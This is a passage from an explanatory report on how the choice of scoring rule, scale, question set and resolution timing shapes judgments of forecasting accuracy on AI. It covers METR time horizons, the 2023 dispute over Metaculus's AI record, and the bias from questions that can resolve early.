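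Real-world measures can change at a different speed from benchmarks. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents extrapolated two- or threefold growth. Their starting figure was also too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct total at $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives $19.2 billion, far below the result. Public concern changed so little that a forecast of no change would have missed by less than 0.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the median respondent. Someone who expected AI to transform everything quickly would have done well on revenue and badly on public opinion.

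The choice of measure also determines whether a question tests the disagreement people care about. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that some people have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to useful work, not because they expect low scores. Benchmark questions can't distinguish them from people with short timelines. This weakens an inference in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which "naively" takes the accurate benchmark forecasts as a sign that human-level AI is on track for 2030. Respondents could forecast the scores accurately and still be wrong about what those scores imply for human-level AI.

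### One forecast on several scales

The form of the answer matters as well as its subject. Suppose two people had forecast 2025 revenue, one with the slow view and a median of $16 billion, the same as the survey's, and the other with the fast view and a median of $50 billion. Each gives an 80% probability that the result will be within a factor of two of their median, using a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The result was $30.4 billion.

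| How the forecasts are scored | Slow view | Fast view | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Above $20 billion?" (yes), Brier score | 0.44 | 0.002 | Fast |
| "Above $40 billion?" (no), Brier score | 0.002 | 0.44 | Slow |
| CRPS in billions of dollars | 8.8 | 12.8 | Slow |
| CRPS on a logarithmic scale | 0.40 | 0.30 | Fast |
| Log score in billions of dollars | −4.42 | −4.14 | Fast |
| Log score on a logarithmic scale | −1.01 | −0.73 | Fast |

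Each person's forecast is the same in every row. With a fixed threshold, the winner depends on whether the question writer chooses $20 billion or $40 billion. The CRPS covers every threshold, but the scale determines how much weight each range of thresholds gets. In dollars, the result is closer to $16 billion than to $50 billion. On a logarithmic scale, which measures ratios, it is closer to $50 billion, because $50 billion is about 1.6 times the result and the result is 1.9 times $16 billion.

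Differences in log score stay the same. If *f*(*y*) is a forecast's probability density in dollars at the result *y*, its density on the logarithmic scale is *y* × *f*(*y*), so

log score on the logarithmic scale = ln *f*(*y*) + ln *y*

The extra term, ln 30.4 ≈ 3.41, depends on the result, not the forecast, so both people gain the same amount and the fast forecaster stays ahead by 0.28 on either scale.

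When a quantity grows multiplicatively, scoring forecasts in raw units penalizes an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor. A continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) in dollars or hours therefore tends to favor forecasts of slower growth. This matters a lot for METR's measure of AI ability, which has doubled many times.

### How METR task length works

METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model becomes likely to fail at it. METR calls this the "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful attempts took. Each model then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*:

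*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the length for 80% success, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% length is about 71 minutes. Both lengths measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete.

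METR's estimates have wide error bars. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% success was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the measure's creators said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Much of the uncertainty comes from having only about 230 tasks, few of them long. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

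The estimate also depends on the curve fitted to the results. In a test that METR (2026) published in March, an analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the model's 50% length fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Similarly, a model that improves on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% length. A forecaster who correctly predicts that a model will improve can therefore still lose points.

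In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases and count as equal progress on a logarithmic scale, so even a sensible choice of scale doesn't make all doublings comparable.

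### What happens to forecasts when the measure changes

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a model is estimated to complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with almost eight months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

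The medians were close to METR's long-run trend, in which task length doubles every six to seven months and would grow from 1.5 hours in April to between 3.4 and 4 hours by December. But lengths had recently grown about sixfold in nine months. At that pace they would reach about 8 hours by December, which makes the medians look far too cautious. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January and wrote on Planned Obsolescence a month later that the ones about software already seemed much too conservative.

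METR doesn't test every model. In May, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models it had not measured. The longest task length it has published can therefore be shorter than the best model's true one, which favors forecasts of slow progress.

Revisions to a benchmark's analysis can favor either fast or slow forecasts, even when the models stay the same. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction reduced by up to 20% the task lengths at which recent models were estimated to succeed half the time, and generally raised the lengths for 80% success. It therefore favored forecasts of slow progress on questions about 50% success and forecasts of fast progress on questions about 80% success.

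The choice of which tasks to count can matter more. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, which AI companies can't have seen. METR considers either approach reasonable. Someone who had put 80% on a model reaching 8 hours would get a Brier score of 0.04 if all tasks counted and 0.64 if only the private tasks did.

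METR made a larger change in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on tasks where success required judgment. For example, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Longer tasks raise the limit on what the benchmark can measure, but a new mix of tasks can also raise or lower the scores of models that METR had already measured. Forecasters who answered in the spring were predicting scores on the old mix.

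Asking about the rate of growth can reduce the effect of errors in measured task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. Systematic errors in those times could change the models' task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every length by the same amount does not change the doubling time.

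Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies a question from AI Digest's survey for 2026. If METR releases a clear successor to its task set, with comparable difficulty at each length, the market will resolve using the new version. Somebody will have to judge whether more open-ended tasks are comparable. The market's ranges are also narrow, at half a month each between three and seven months, so a 10% change in a four-month doubling time, or 0.4 months, can move the answer from one range to the next.

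## The dispute over Metaculus's record on AI questions

Two analyses of Metaculus's AI forecasts came out in spring 2023. The earlier one found that the crowd was about as accurate as random guessing, and Metaculus replied that the crowd did much better. Their headline Brier scores differed by only 0.03. The dispute was mostly about which questions to count and what to compare the scores with.

### Which questions are about AI

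*Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, posted in March 2023, compared the accuracy of the Community Prediction, the site's recency-weighted median, across categories. On Metaculus's track record page, the average Brier score was 0.126 over all questions but 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence". Since a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, the post described the AI forecasts as close to random. The post's own calculation, which left out grouped questions, gave 0.151 for all questions and 0.230 for AI.

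Metaculus (2023) published its own analysis on 30 May. It counted every question in at least one of four categories, including "AI and machine learning" and a series called "Forecasting AI Progress". The Community Prediction scored 0.207 on the 64 resolved yes-or-no questions this produced. The March post had mentioned that other categories also contained AI questions, but its headline figure of 0.237 covered only the 46 questions in one category. The 18 questions left out because of their category labels must have averaged about 0.13 to bring the average down to 0.207, so the crowd did far better on them.

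The larger set is the fairer sample, but it mixes questions on subjects as different as export bans, AI laws, company strategies and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus acknowledged that a good record across all of these doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question. For example, someone could forecast AI laws well and still be badly wrong about what AI will be able to do.

Researchers also filter questions by popularity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of errors that AI models and human forecasters share, kept only yes-or-no questions with at least 20 forecasters and a clear resolution between 2019 and 2025. That left 568 questions, whereas Metaculus's track record page already covered about 1,700 in March 2023. A popularity filter may change measured accuracy. In the March post, the crowd did worse on AI questions with more predictions (a correlation of 0.32),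 but with only 33 questions this could be chance.

### Why 0.25 is a weak yardstick

As the first section showed, even a forecaster who correctly gives an event a probability of *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*).

| True probability | Expected Brier score of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.24 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 |

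Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is worse than 0.207 for any question with a probability between about 29% and 71%. A score near 0.25 can come from poor forecasting or from questions that were close to coin flips, and the average alone doesn't show which.

Metaculus tested the crowd's calibration with a simulation. It assumed that each of the 64 questions would resolve yes with the crowd's average probability for that question, then drew random outcomes many times. The simulated scores were worse than the crowd's actual score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the actual score is consistent with perfect calibration. But this doesn't show whether the crowd was near chance, because a crowd that said 50% on every question would also be perfectly calibrated if half of them resolved yes, and it would have no skill.

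The crowd's lead over a constant 50% forecast is also less certain than Metaculus's phrase "far better" implies. If all the forecasts had been 30% or 70%, the average Brier score over 64 independent questions would have a standard error of about 0.023, so the crowd's lead of 0.043 would be a little under two standard errors. AI questions tend to have correlated outcomes, which makes the uncertainty larger.

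A forecast of 50% is also easy to beat when most questions resolve no. Metaculus reports that 70% of the questions in its main feed resolve that way. Someone who knew only this and always answered 30% would score 0.21, much worse than the crowd's 0.126 over all questions. In the "artificial intelligence" category, about 36.5% of the questions resolved yes, and always answering 36.5% would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd's 0.237. The comparison is harsh because nobody could have known that rate in advance, but it supports the March post's doubts about that category.

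The room for skill also varies by subject. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* notes that prediction markets beat a 50% forecast by only 0.04 on sports, while Metaculus's professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. The crowd's 0.043 on AI is close to the sports figure, which people don't usually take as evidence that betting markets lack skill at forecasting sports.

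### The range sets the baseline

Metaculus also scored 88 AI questions with numerical answers. It rescaled each question's permitted range to run from 0 to 1 before calculating the CRPS, so errors are measured as a fraction of the range. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, while a guess that spreads probability evenly over the range scored 0.172. This gives the Community Prediction a skill of 44%, compared with 17% on the yes-or-no questions when the baseline is a 50% forecast.

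The uniform guess depends entirely on the range, and the question writer chooses the range. On the rescaled question, with the result at *y*, a uniform guess has a CRPS of

(*y*³ + (1 − *y*)³) / 3

If a forecast spreads probability evenly over a question's whole range, its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), divided by the width of the range, is 0.083 when the result lands in the middle and 0.333 when it lands at either end. Suppose a question asks about a company's revenue, one person spreads their probability evenly between $40 billion and $70 billion, and the result is $60 billion. Their CRPS is $3.3 billion whatever the question's range, but their measured skill depends on that range.

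| Range offered | Forecaster's CRPS | Uniform guess | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40–80 billion | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0% |
| $0–100 billion | 0.033 | 0.093 | 64% |
| $0–500 billion | 0.007 | 0.228 | 97% |

With the widest range, the uniform guess has a median of $250 billion, so almost all of the forecaster's credit comes from knowing that this is absurd. Metaculus says its forecasters did considerably better on numerical questions than on yes-or-no ones, but wide ranges could also explain the difference.

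### Which of Metaculus's two forecasts was better

At the time, Metaculus calculated a "Metaculus Prediction" as well as the Community Prediction. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the combined forecast further from the middle, because averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too close to the middle.

| AI questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Better |
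|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no, Brier score (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.182 | Metaculus |
| 88 numerical, CRPS (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.103 | Community |
| Numerical, log score (higher is better) | 0.969 | 0.842 | Community |

Whether the adjustment helped depends on the kind of question. On the numerical questions, the size of the gap between the two forecasts also depends on the score. Metaculus called them roughly equal on CRPS, but the community had a clearer lead on the log score. One commenter on the analysis mistook the community's log score of 0.969 for the worse figure, because lower is better on the other two scores, and later corrected the comment.

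Metaculus explained that the log score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. On its worst numerical AI questions, the crowd was already overconfident, and the adjustment made the forecast even more confident. The example below compares a bell curve centered on 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with a sharpened version that has a standard deviation of 0.05. The log scores include Metaculus's small minimum density.

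| | Original forecast | Sharpened forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Result 0.4, log score | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Result 0.6, log score | −0.60 | −4.37 |
| Result 0.4, CRPS | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Result 0.6, CRPS | 0.145 | 0.172 |

Under the log score, sharpening a forecast gains 0.7 when the forecast is exactly right and loses 3.8 when it's wrong. Under the CRPS, it gains 0.011 and loses 0.027, a much milder penalty relative to the gain. The CRPS on a rescaled range can never be worse than 1, but the log score can be arbitrarily bad without the minimum density.

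### Averaging over a question's lifetime

People on Metaculus can change their forecasts until a question closes, so the site has to turn a series of forecasts into one score. If *t*₀ is the time of the first forecast, *t*₁ the time the question closes, and *S*(*p*ₜ, *o*) the score at time *t* of the forecast then standing, the time-weighted score is

1 / (*t*₁ − *t*₀) × ∫ *S*(*p*ₜ, *o*) d*t*

with the integral running from *t*₀ to *t*₁. In Metaculus's example, one forecast stands for a day and its replacement for two days, so they count for a third and two-thirds of the total.

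This rewards people for updating. It also gives a lot of weight to any period when the answer has become obvious. For example, a question might open on 1 January and ask whether a company will enter an AI model in a contest on 31 December. Ana gives 60% and Ben 30%. On 1 April the company announces that it won't take part, and both drop to 2% for the rest of the year.

| What the score covers | Ana | Ben |
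|---|---|---|
| January to March | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| The whole year, time-weighted | 0.090 | 0.023 |
| The final forecast only | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

Before the announcement, Ana's forecast was worse than a coin flip. Her time-weighted score is excellent because for the nine months afterward she only had to remember the news. Counting those months also shrinks Ben's lead from 0.27 to 0.07, and scoring only the final forecasts removes it. If the question writer had closed the question at the end of March, Ana's score would have been four times as bad.

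The same choice affects the site's published record. A reader of the March post looked up the crowd's score over all questions and got 0.092 instead of 0.126, because the track record page scored forecasts at the moment of resolution by default and the post's author had selected "all times". The reader briefly wondered whether Metaculus had chosen the flattering option on purpose, then decided that the two settings probably served different purposes. In a later article on comparing forecasters, Metaculus argued that platforms should commit to a scoring method before collecting data, because once the results are in, someone can usually find a method that supports the conclusion they prefer.

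### Baseline and peer scores

In November 2023, Metaculus replaced its old points system with two scores based on the log score. The baseline score compares a forecast with a fixed guess that gives every outcome the same probability. The general formula, according to Metaculus, is

baseline score = 100 × (log score of the forecast − log score of the baseline) / scale

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A 50% forecast scores 0, and an 80% forecast scores 68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't.

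The baseline score uses the same weak benchmark as the 2023 dispute. If 70% of questions resolve no, a person who always answers 30% averages about +12. As of November 2023, the average baseline score on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions was +13. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because real scores include periods before people had made a forecast, but a positive baseline score clearly doesn't show much skill.

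The peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. The peer scores on each question add up to zero. The measure corrects for difficulty because a hard question lowers everyone's log score. Metaculus describes it as a natural way to compare forecasters who answer different questions.

Like the standardized scores in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, peer scores therefore don't reflect errors that all forecasters share. If a benchmark result occurs, a forecaster who gave it 20% when the others gave 10% earns a peer score of +69 but a baseline score of −132. Peer scores can show that people with the fast view forecast better than the rest of the site, but not that their forecasts were accurate.

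For both scores, Metaculus counts the time before a person's first forecast as 0. In one of its examples, a question is open for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster who misses the first day and then has baseline scores of −32, +49, +49 and +68 averages +27. Under a peer score, a missing day counts as an average performance, so joining late lowers a good forecaster's score and raises a bad one's. Someone who would earn +20 throughout but joins halfway gets +10, and someone who would earn −20 gets −10. If a question resolves early, Metaculus also counts the time from then until the scheduled closing date as 0, for reasons the next section covers.

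Metaculus first ranked its peer accuracy leaderboard by average score, and the winners were lucky people who had answered fewer than five questions. It then required at least 30 questions, and nearly all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. The final system adds imaginary questions with a score of 0 until a person's total reaches 40, so an average of +30 on ten questions becomes +7.5. This reduces the effect of luck but penalizes specialists. Someone who answers 15 AI questions very well and no others can rank below a generalist who does moderately well on 40.

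Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which count only a person's forecast at one moment, usually when the site first reveals the Community Prediction. In the contest example, a spot score taken in January would give Ben full credit for his better judgment. Metaculus has considered a leaderboard based on forecasts a tenth of the way through each question's lifetime, which would reward early judgment without requiring constant updating.

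### Accuracy by forecast horizon

People who quote Metaculus on AI usually care about events years away, so its long-horizon record matters most. In the comments on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the author listed average Brier scores for the forecasts in place at various times before resolution.

| Time before resolution | Crowd, all questions | Crowd, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI |
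|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 (1,710 questions) | 0.198 (46) | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) | 0.007 |

At six months or more, the crowd's AI forecasts were about as good as always answering 50%. The Metaculus Prediction, however, seems to improve as the horizon grows from one month to a year. This is probably because the scores at each horizon cover different questions, since people are unlikely to know more about AI a year ahead than a month ahead. Only 13 AI questions had been open long enough for a one-year score, and they may have been easier, or the weighting may have done well on them by luck. The author also noted that questions with long lifetimes resolve yes less often, which makes good Brier scores easier to get.

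niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, studied this problem with about 48,000 records of the crowd's forecast on 557 Metaculus questions, and a similar number of forecasts from PredictionBook, an older and less formal site. There are three ways to compare horizon with accuracy, and they gave different answers.

- Across all forecasts, regardless of question, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. The effect is almost nothing, and its direction differs between the sites.
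- Across questions, those open for longer had slightly *better* scores, though on Metaculus the correlation was −0.01 and could easily be chance.
- Within a single question, forecasts made closer to the resolution were generally more accurate, on both sites.

These results can all be true at once. Suppose the forecasts on a long question score 0.10 when made 300 days ahead and 0.06 at 100 days, while those on a short question score 0.25 at 30 days and 0.20 on the last day. Accuracy improves with time on each question, but in the combined data the forecasts made 100 or more days ahead average 0.08 and the later ones 0.225. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

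niplav suggests that the long-range questions in such data tend to be about things that move slowly and that scientists model well, such as population and climate, while the short-range ones tend to be about markets and elections. AI doesn't fit either group neatly. The longest horizon in the Metaculus data was also under four years, and half the forecasts were made within about four months of the resolution. niplav fitted curves to estimate how far ahead Metaculus forecasts become no better than chance, and got 3.6 years with one curve and 75 days with another. Neither estimate is much use for judging a forecast about 2035.

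*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, which draws on niplav's work, reports that forecasters on both sites overestimated the chance that a question would resolve yes, and more so at longer horizons.

### The newest record on AI questions

The most recent detailed analysis of Metaculus's AI forecasts seems to be *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). Open Philanthropy, where Prieto worked, had paid for the tournament's questions. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved clearly. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed.

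About 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform guess. The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, even though the tournament offered prizes. AI may be harder to forecast, but the gap could also reflect how the question writers set the ranges, because widening a range raises everyone's log score by the logarithm of the factor by which it widens. In the revenue example, widening the range from $100 billion to $500 billion adds 1.6 to every score without anyone forecasting better, which is slightly more than the 1.5 gap.

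Prieto also found no clear difference in accuracy between questions with horizons of less than a year and those of around two years. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The direction of the measured bias would therefore have depended on which of these questions a tournament included.

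Prieto doubted whether some questions in the second group were very informative about AI. Several concerned the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Some of the top machines don't have the graphics chips used for AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. People with the fast view could reasonably object to losing credit on such questions.

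An earlier analysis of 64 AI questions, from July 2021, found weak evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Most of the questions in Prieto's tournament came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the errors have changed since then. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high in Prieto's data. In the 2025 survey described in the previous section, AI Futures Project found that the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

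A record from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how accurate Metaculus is on AI today. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It also recommends standard question formats and resolution criteria to make those records easier to compare. Giving more weight to people with good records can make combined forecasts substantially more accurate, but how to do this for long-range questions is still an open problem.

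## Questions that can resolve early

Many AI questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, such as whether a model will pass a certain test before 2030. These questions are early-resolving because they can resolve yes on any day before the deadline but can resolve no only at the deadline. Suppose 100 such questions each cover a different milestone with a 10% chance of being reached this year, and all of them close at midnight on 31 December. A forecaster who expects fast progress gives every question 20%, and one who expects slow progress gives every question 5%. Someone adds up the scores so far in the last week of December, when ten milestones have been reached and the other 90 questions are still open.

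| Questions counted | Fast view, average Brier score | Slow view, average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 that have resolved yes | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| All 100, after the deadline | 0.100 | 0.0925 |

The fast forecaster is well ahead in December and slightly behind in January. The January result is correct, because the other forecaster's 5% is closer to the true 10% than the fast forecaster's 20% is.

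### Counting only what has happened

Lehmann (2025) names this distortion in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. Any count taken before all the deadlines have passed contains too many events that came sooner than expected, so even perfect forecasts look too low. Lehmann simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 random events and checked the forecaster's calibration at ten points in time. The forecasts seemed too low until the final check, when every deadline had passed.

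A few such questions can affect a forecasting record. In August 2024, Metaculus had 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions, 35 of which had deadlines still in the future. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including these 35 questions, 1.7% of the total, raised the frequency of yes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the answer is known. Metaculus already corrects for the bias in its public track record.

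The bias can make AI progress look faster than forecasters expected even when it was slower. The July 2021 analysis from the previous section also covered all 41 of Metaculus's questions about the dates of AI developments. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected, which on its own suggests that AI was progressing faster than forecast. But the crowd had given all 41 questions some chance of resolving by then, and those chances add up to between 6 and 16 resolutions. Seven is near the bottom of that range, so the crowd had probably expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

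Levermore (2023) avoided the problem by scoring every milestone on one date, including those AI had not reached. The milestones were 32 narrow tasks from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech as well as humans do. By Levermore's judgment, AI had reached 10 of them by early 2023, and the researchers had expected about 9. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away (about 0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29).

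Applying the same method to only the ten milestones that AI reached gives a Brier score of 0.56, more than twice as bad as always answering 50%. Someone who looked only at those ten would conclude that the researchers badly underestimated AI. Which milestones AI reached is debatable, and Levermore thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15, but the choice of which questions to count matters more than that uncertainty.

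The same selection reveals answers when researchers test AI systems on old questions. If a question about an event "before 2036" already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be yes, and a model that knows the date of the test can work this out without forecasting anything. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another had resolved early. They recommend keeping only questions for which researchers could have checked every possible answer by the test date.

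### Why an impatient forecaster leans towards yes

Leaving out questions whose deadlines have not passed corrects a forecasting record afterwards, but Hoga and Lehmann (2026) argue in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that questions that can resolve early also change the forecasts people make. Someone who forecasts yes may be proved right next month, while someone who forecasts no has to wait for the deadline. Forecasters who prefer to get credit sooner therefore gain by overstating the probability of yes.

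Suppose a question runs for two periods, and the forecaster's score arrives as soon as the answer is known. Let *q* be the forecaster's true probability of yes, *e* the part of it that falls in the first period, and *g* the probability reported. An impatient forecaster cares (1 + *d*) times as much about a score that arrives after the first period as about the same score after the second. The expected Brier penalty, as this forecaster feels it, is

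*e*(1 + *d*)(1 − *g*)² + (*q* − *e*)(1 − *g*)² + (1 − *q*)*g*² = (*q* + *de*)(1 − *g*)² + (1 − *q*)*g*²

It is smallest when (*q* + *de*)(1 − *g*) = (1 − *q*)*g*, which gives

*g* = (*q* + *de*) / (1 + *de*)

The log score gives the same formula. The best report is the honest one if *d* or *e* is zero, and higher otherwise. For a forecaster who believes a milestone has a 15% chance of arriving in each period, and so a 30% chance overall, the best reports are as follows.

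| Extra value of a score that arrives one period sooner (*d*) | Best report |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| 10% | 31.0% |
| 35% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 39.1% |

The direction of an impatient forecaster's bias depends on which answer can come early. Hoga and Lehmann use the example of a best-of-three series in which Alice leads Bob by one game to none. Alice can win the series in the next game but can lose it only in the third, so an impatient forecaster overstates her chances. If the question were whether Bob will win, the same forecaster would understate his chances.

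A careless averaging rule can have the same effect on a perfectly patient forecaster. Suppose a platform averages each forecaster's score over the time until the question resolves. The first-period forecast then makes up the whole average if yes comes at the end of the first period, and half of it otherwise. Because that forecast counts double when the event comes early, the best first-period report is 39%.

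This is why Metaculus counts the time after an early resolution as 0, a rule it calls score truncation. The rule gives every day of the question's planned life equal weight, so correct early forecasts can earn few points. Someone who forecasts 90% throughout gets a baseline score of +85 if the question resolves yes at its scheduled close, but only +8.5 if the event happens a tenth of the way through. Truncation doesn't remove the incentive that impatience creates, because the score still arrives on the day of the event.

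For questions that ask when something will happen, Hoga and Lehmann prove a more general result using the CRPS. In an impatient forecaster's best report, the probability that the event will have happened by any given date is at least as high as the forecaster believes. This shifts the forecast earlier and raises the stated chance that the event happens before the deadline. The result holds for any impatience in which a later score never counts for more than an earlier one. A forecaster who cares only about the immediate future does best by putting all the probability on the earliest possible date.

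The shift is much larger on longer questions. Suppose a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and a forecaster discounts future scores by 10% a year. The honest median is 5 years away, but the forecaster's best report has a median of 3.8 years. On a similar one-year question, the same discount rate moves the median by about five days. This is one reason to suspect that Metaculus's median dates for general AI are earlier than its forecasters believe, although the available evidence comes from much shorter questions.

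### The evidence from Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann tested the idea on 2,005 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had settled by August 2024, after removing 35 that would have caused a surprisingly-early bias. They sorted the questions by hand into 775 with fixed dates, 798 that could resolve early only as yes, and 197 that could resolve early only as no. They set aside the other 235 because the incentive or the rules were unclear. The main comparison used about 215,000 forecasts from 202 forecasters, each of whom had answered at least 40 fixed-date and 40 early-resolving questions.

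These forecasters were close to perfectly calibrated on fixed-date questions, but their forecasts were too high on questions that could resolve early. When they said 25%, 23.2% of the fixed-date events happened, compared with only 17.1% of the events that could resolve early.

But the two kinds of question also differ in topic. Elections accounted for 25% of the forecasts on fixed-date questions but only 3% of those on early-resolving ones, where technology, health and geopolitics were much more common. Hoga and Lehmann therefore weighted each forecast by topic. If 80% of the questions on a topic can resolve early, a forecast on one of them gets a weight of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, and a forecast on a fixed-date question gets 1 / 0.2, or 5. This makes the mix of topics similar in both groups, except that weighting cannot balance topics that had only one kind of question.

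Different people may also choose different questions, so Hoga and Lehmann fitted separate calibration lines for each forecaster's two sets of forecasts and averaged the differences. Neither adjustment changed the result much. The adjusted lines imply these typical forecasts for events that happen with a given frequency.

| How often the events happen | Typical forecast, fixed-date questions | Typical forecast, early-resolving questions |
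|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |

Poor calibration added about 0.011 to the average Brier score on early-resolving questions and 0.002 on fixed-date questions. The effect is modest, but the miscalibration is mostly in one direction, so it matters more for judging how likely a milestone is than for ranking forecasters.

### Impatience or a bias towards change?

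The forecasts on early-resolving questions were too high, but that doesn't prove that impatience was the cause. People may simply overestimate how often or how soon things change. Most early-resolving questions ask about a change, so this error would also raise those forecasts.

Under the two-period formula, if half the chance of yes falls in each period, the gap of 3.5 points at 30% requires forecasters to value a score about 35% more when it arrives one period sooner. The gap of almost nine points at 70% requires them to value the earlier score more than twice as much. A period here is about two months, since the median forecast in the study was made only 118 days ahead. These preferences are very strong, particularly because the scores are points on a website.

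The formula also predicts that the distortion disappears for near-certain events, because little probability of "no" is left to understate. A forecaster who values early scores twice as much and reports 99% must believe the probability is at least 98%. In the data, events that could resolve early never happened more than 90% of the time, however confident the forecasters were. Impatience can't explain this gap, but overconfidence about how quickly things will happen can.

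Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they can't separate impatience from a mental error that affects the same questions. Their best evidence against such an error comes from the 197 reversed questions, which can resolve no early but can resolve yes only at the end. One asked whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup, which Germany could lose long before the final. Impatient forecasters should give yes too low a probability on these questions, and on average the forecasts were too low, though the pattern was less clear than on the other questions.

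This result counts against a general habit of saying yes. It is weaker evidence against a bias towards change, since someone who overestimates change would also give too little probability to a question such as "Will the prime minister still be in office in December?" Most of the reversed questions were about sports competitions, where neither answer means things stay the same, so they give impatience some support. But they were too few, and covered too narrow a range of subjects, for the full analysis.

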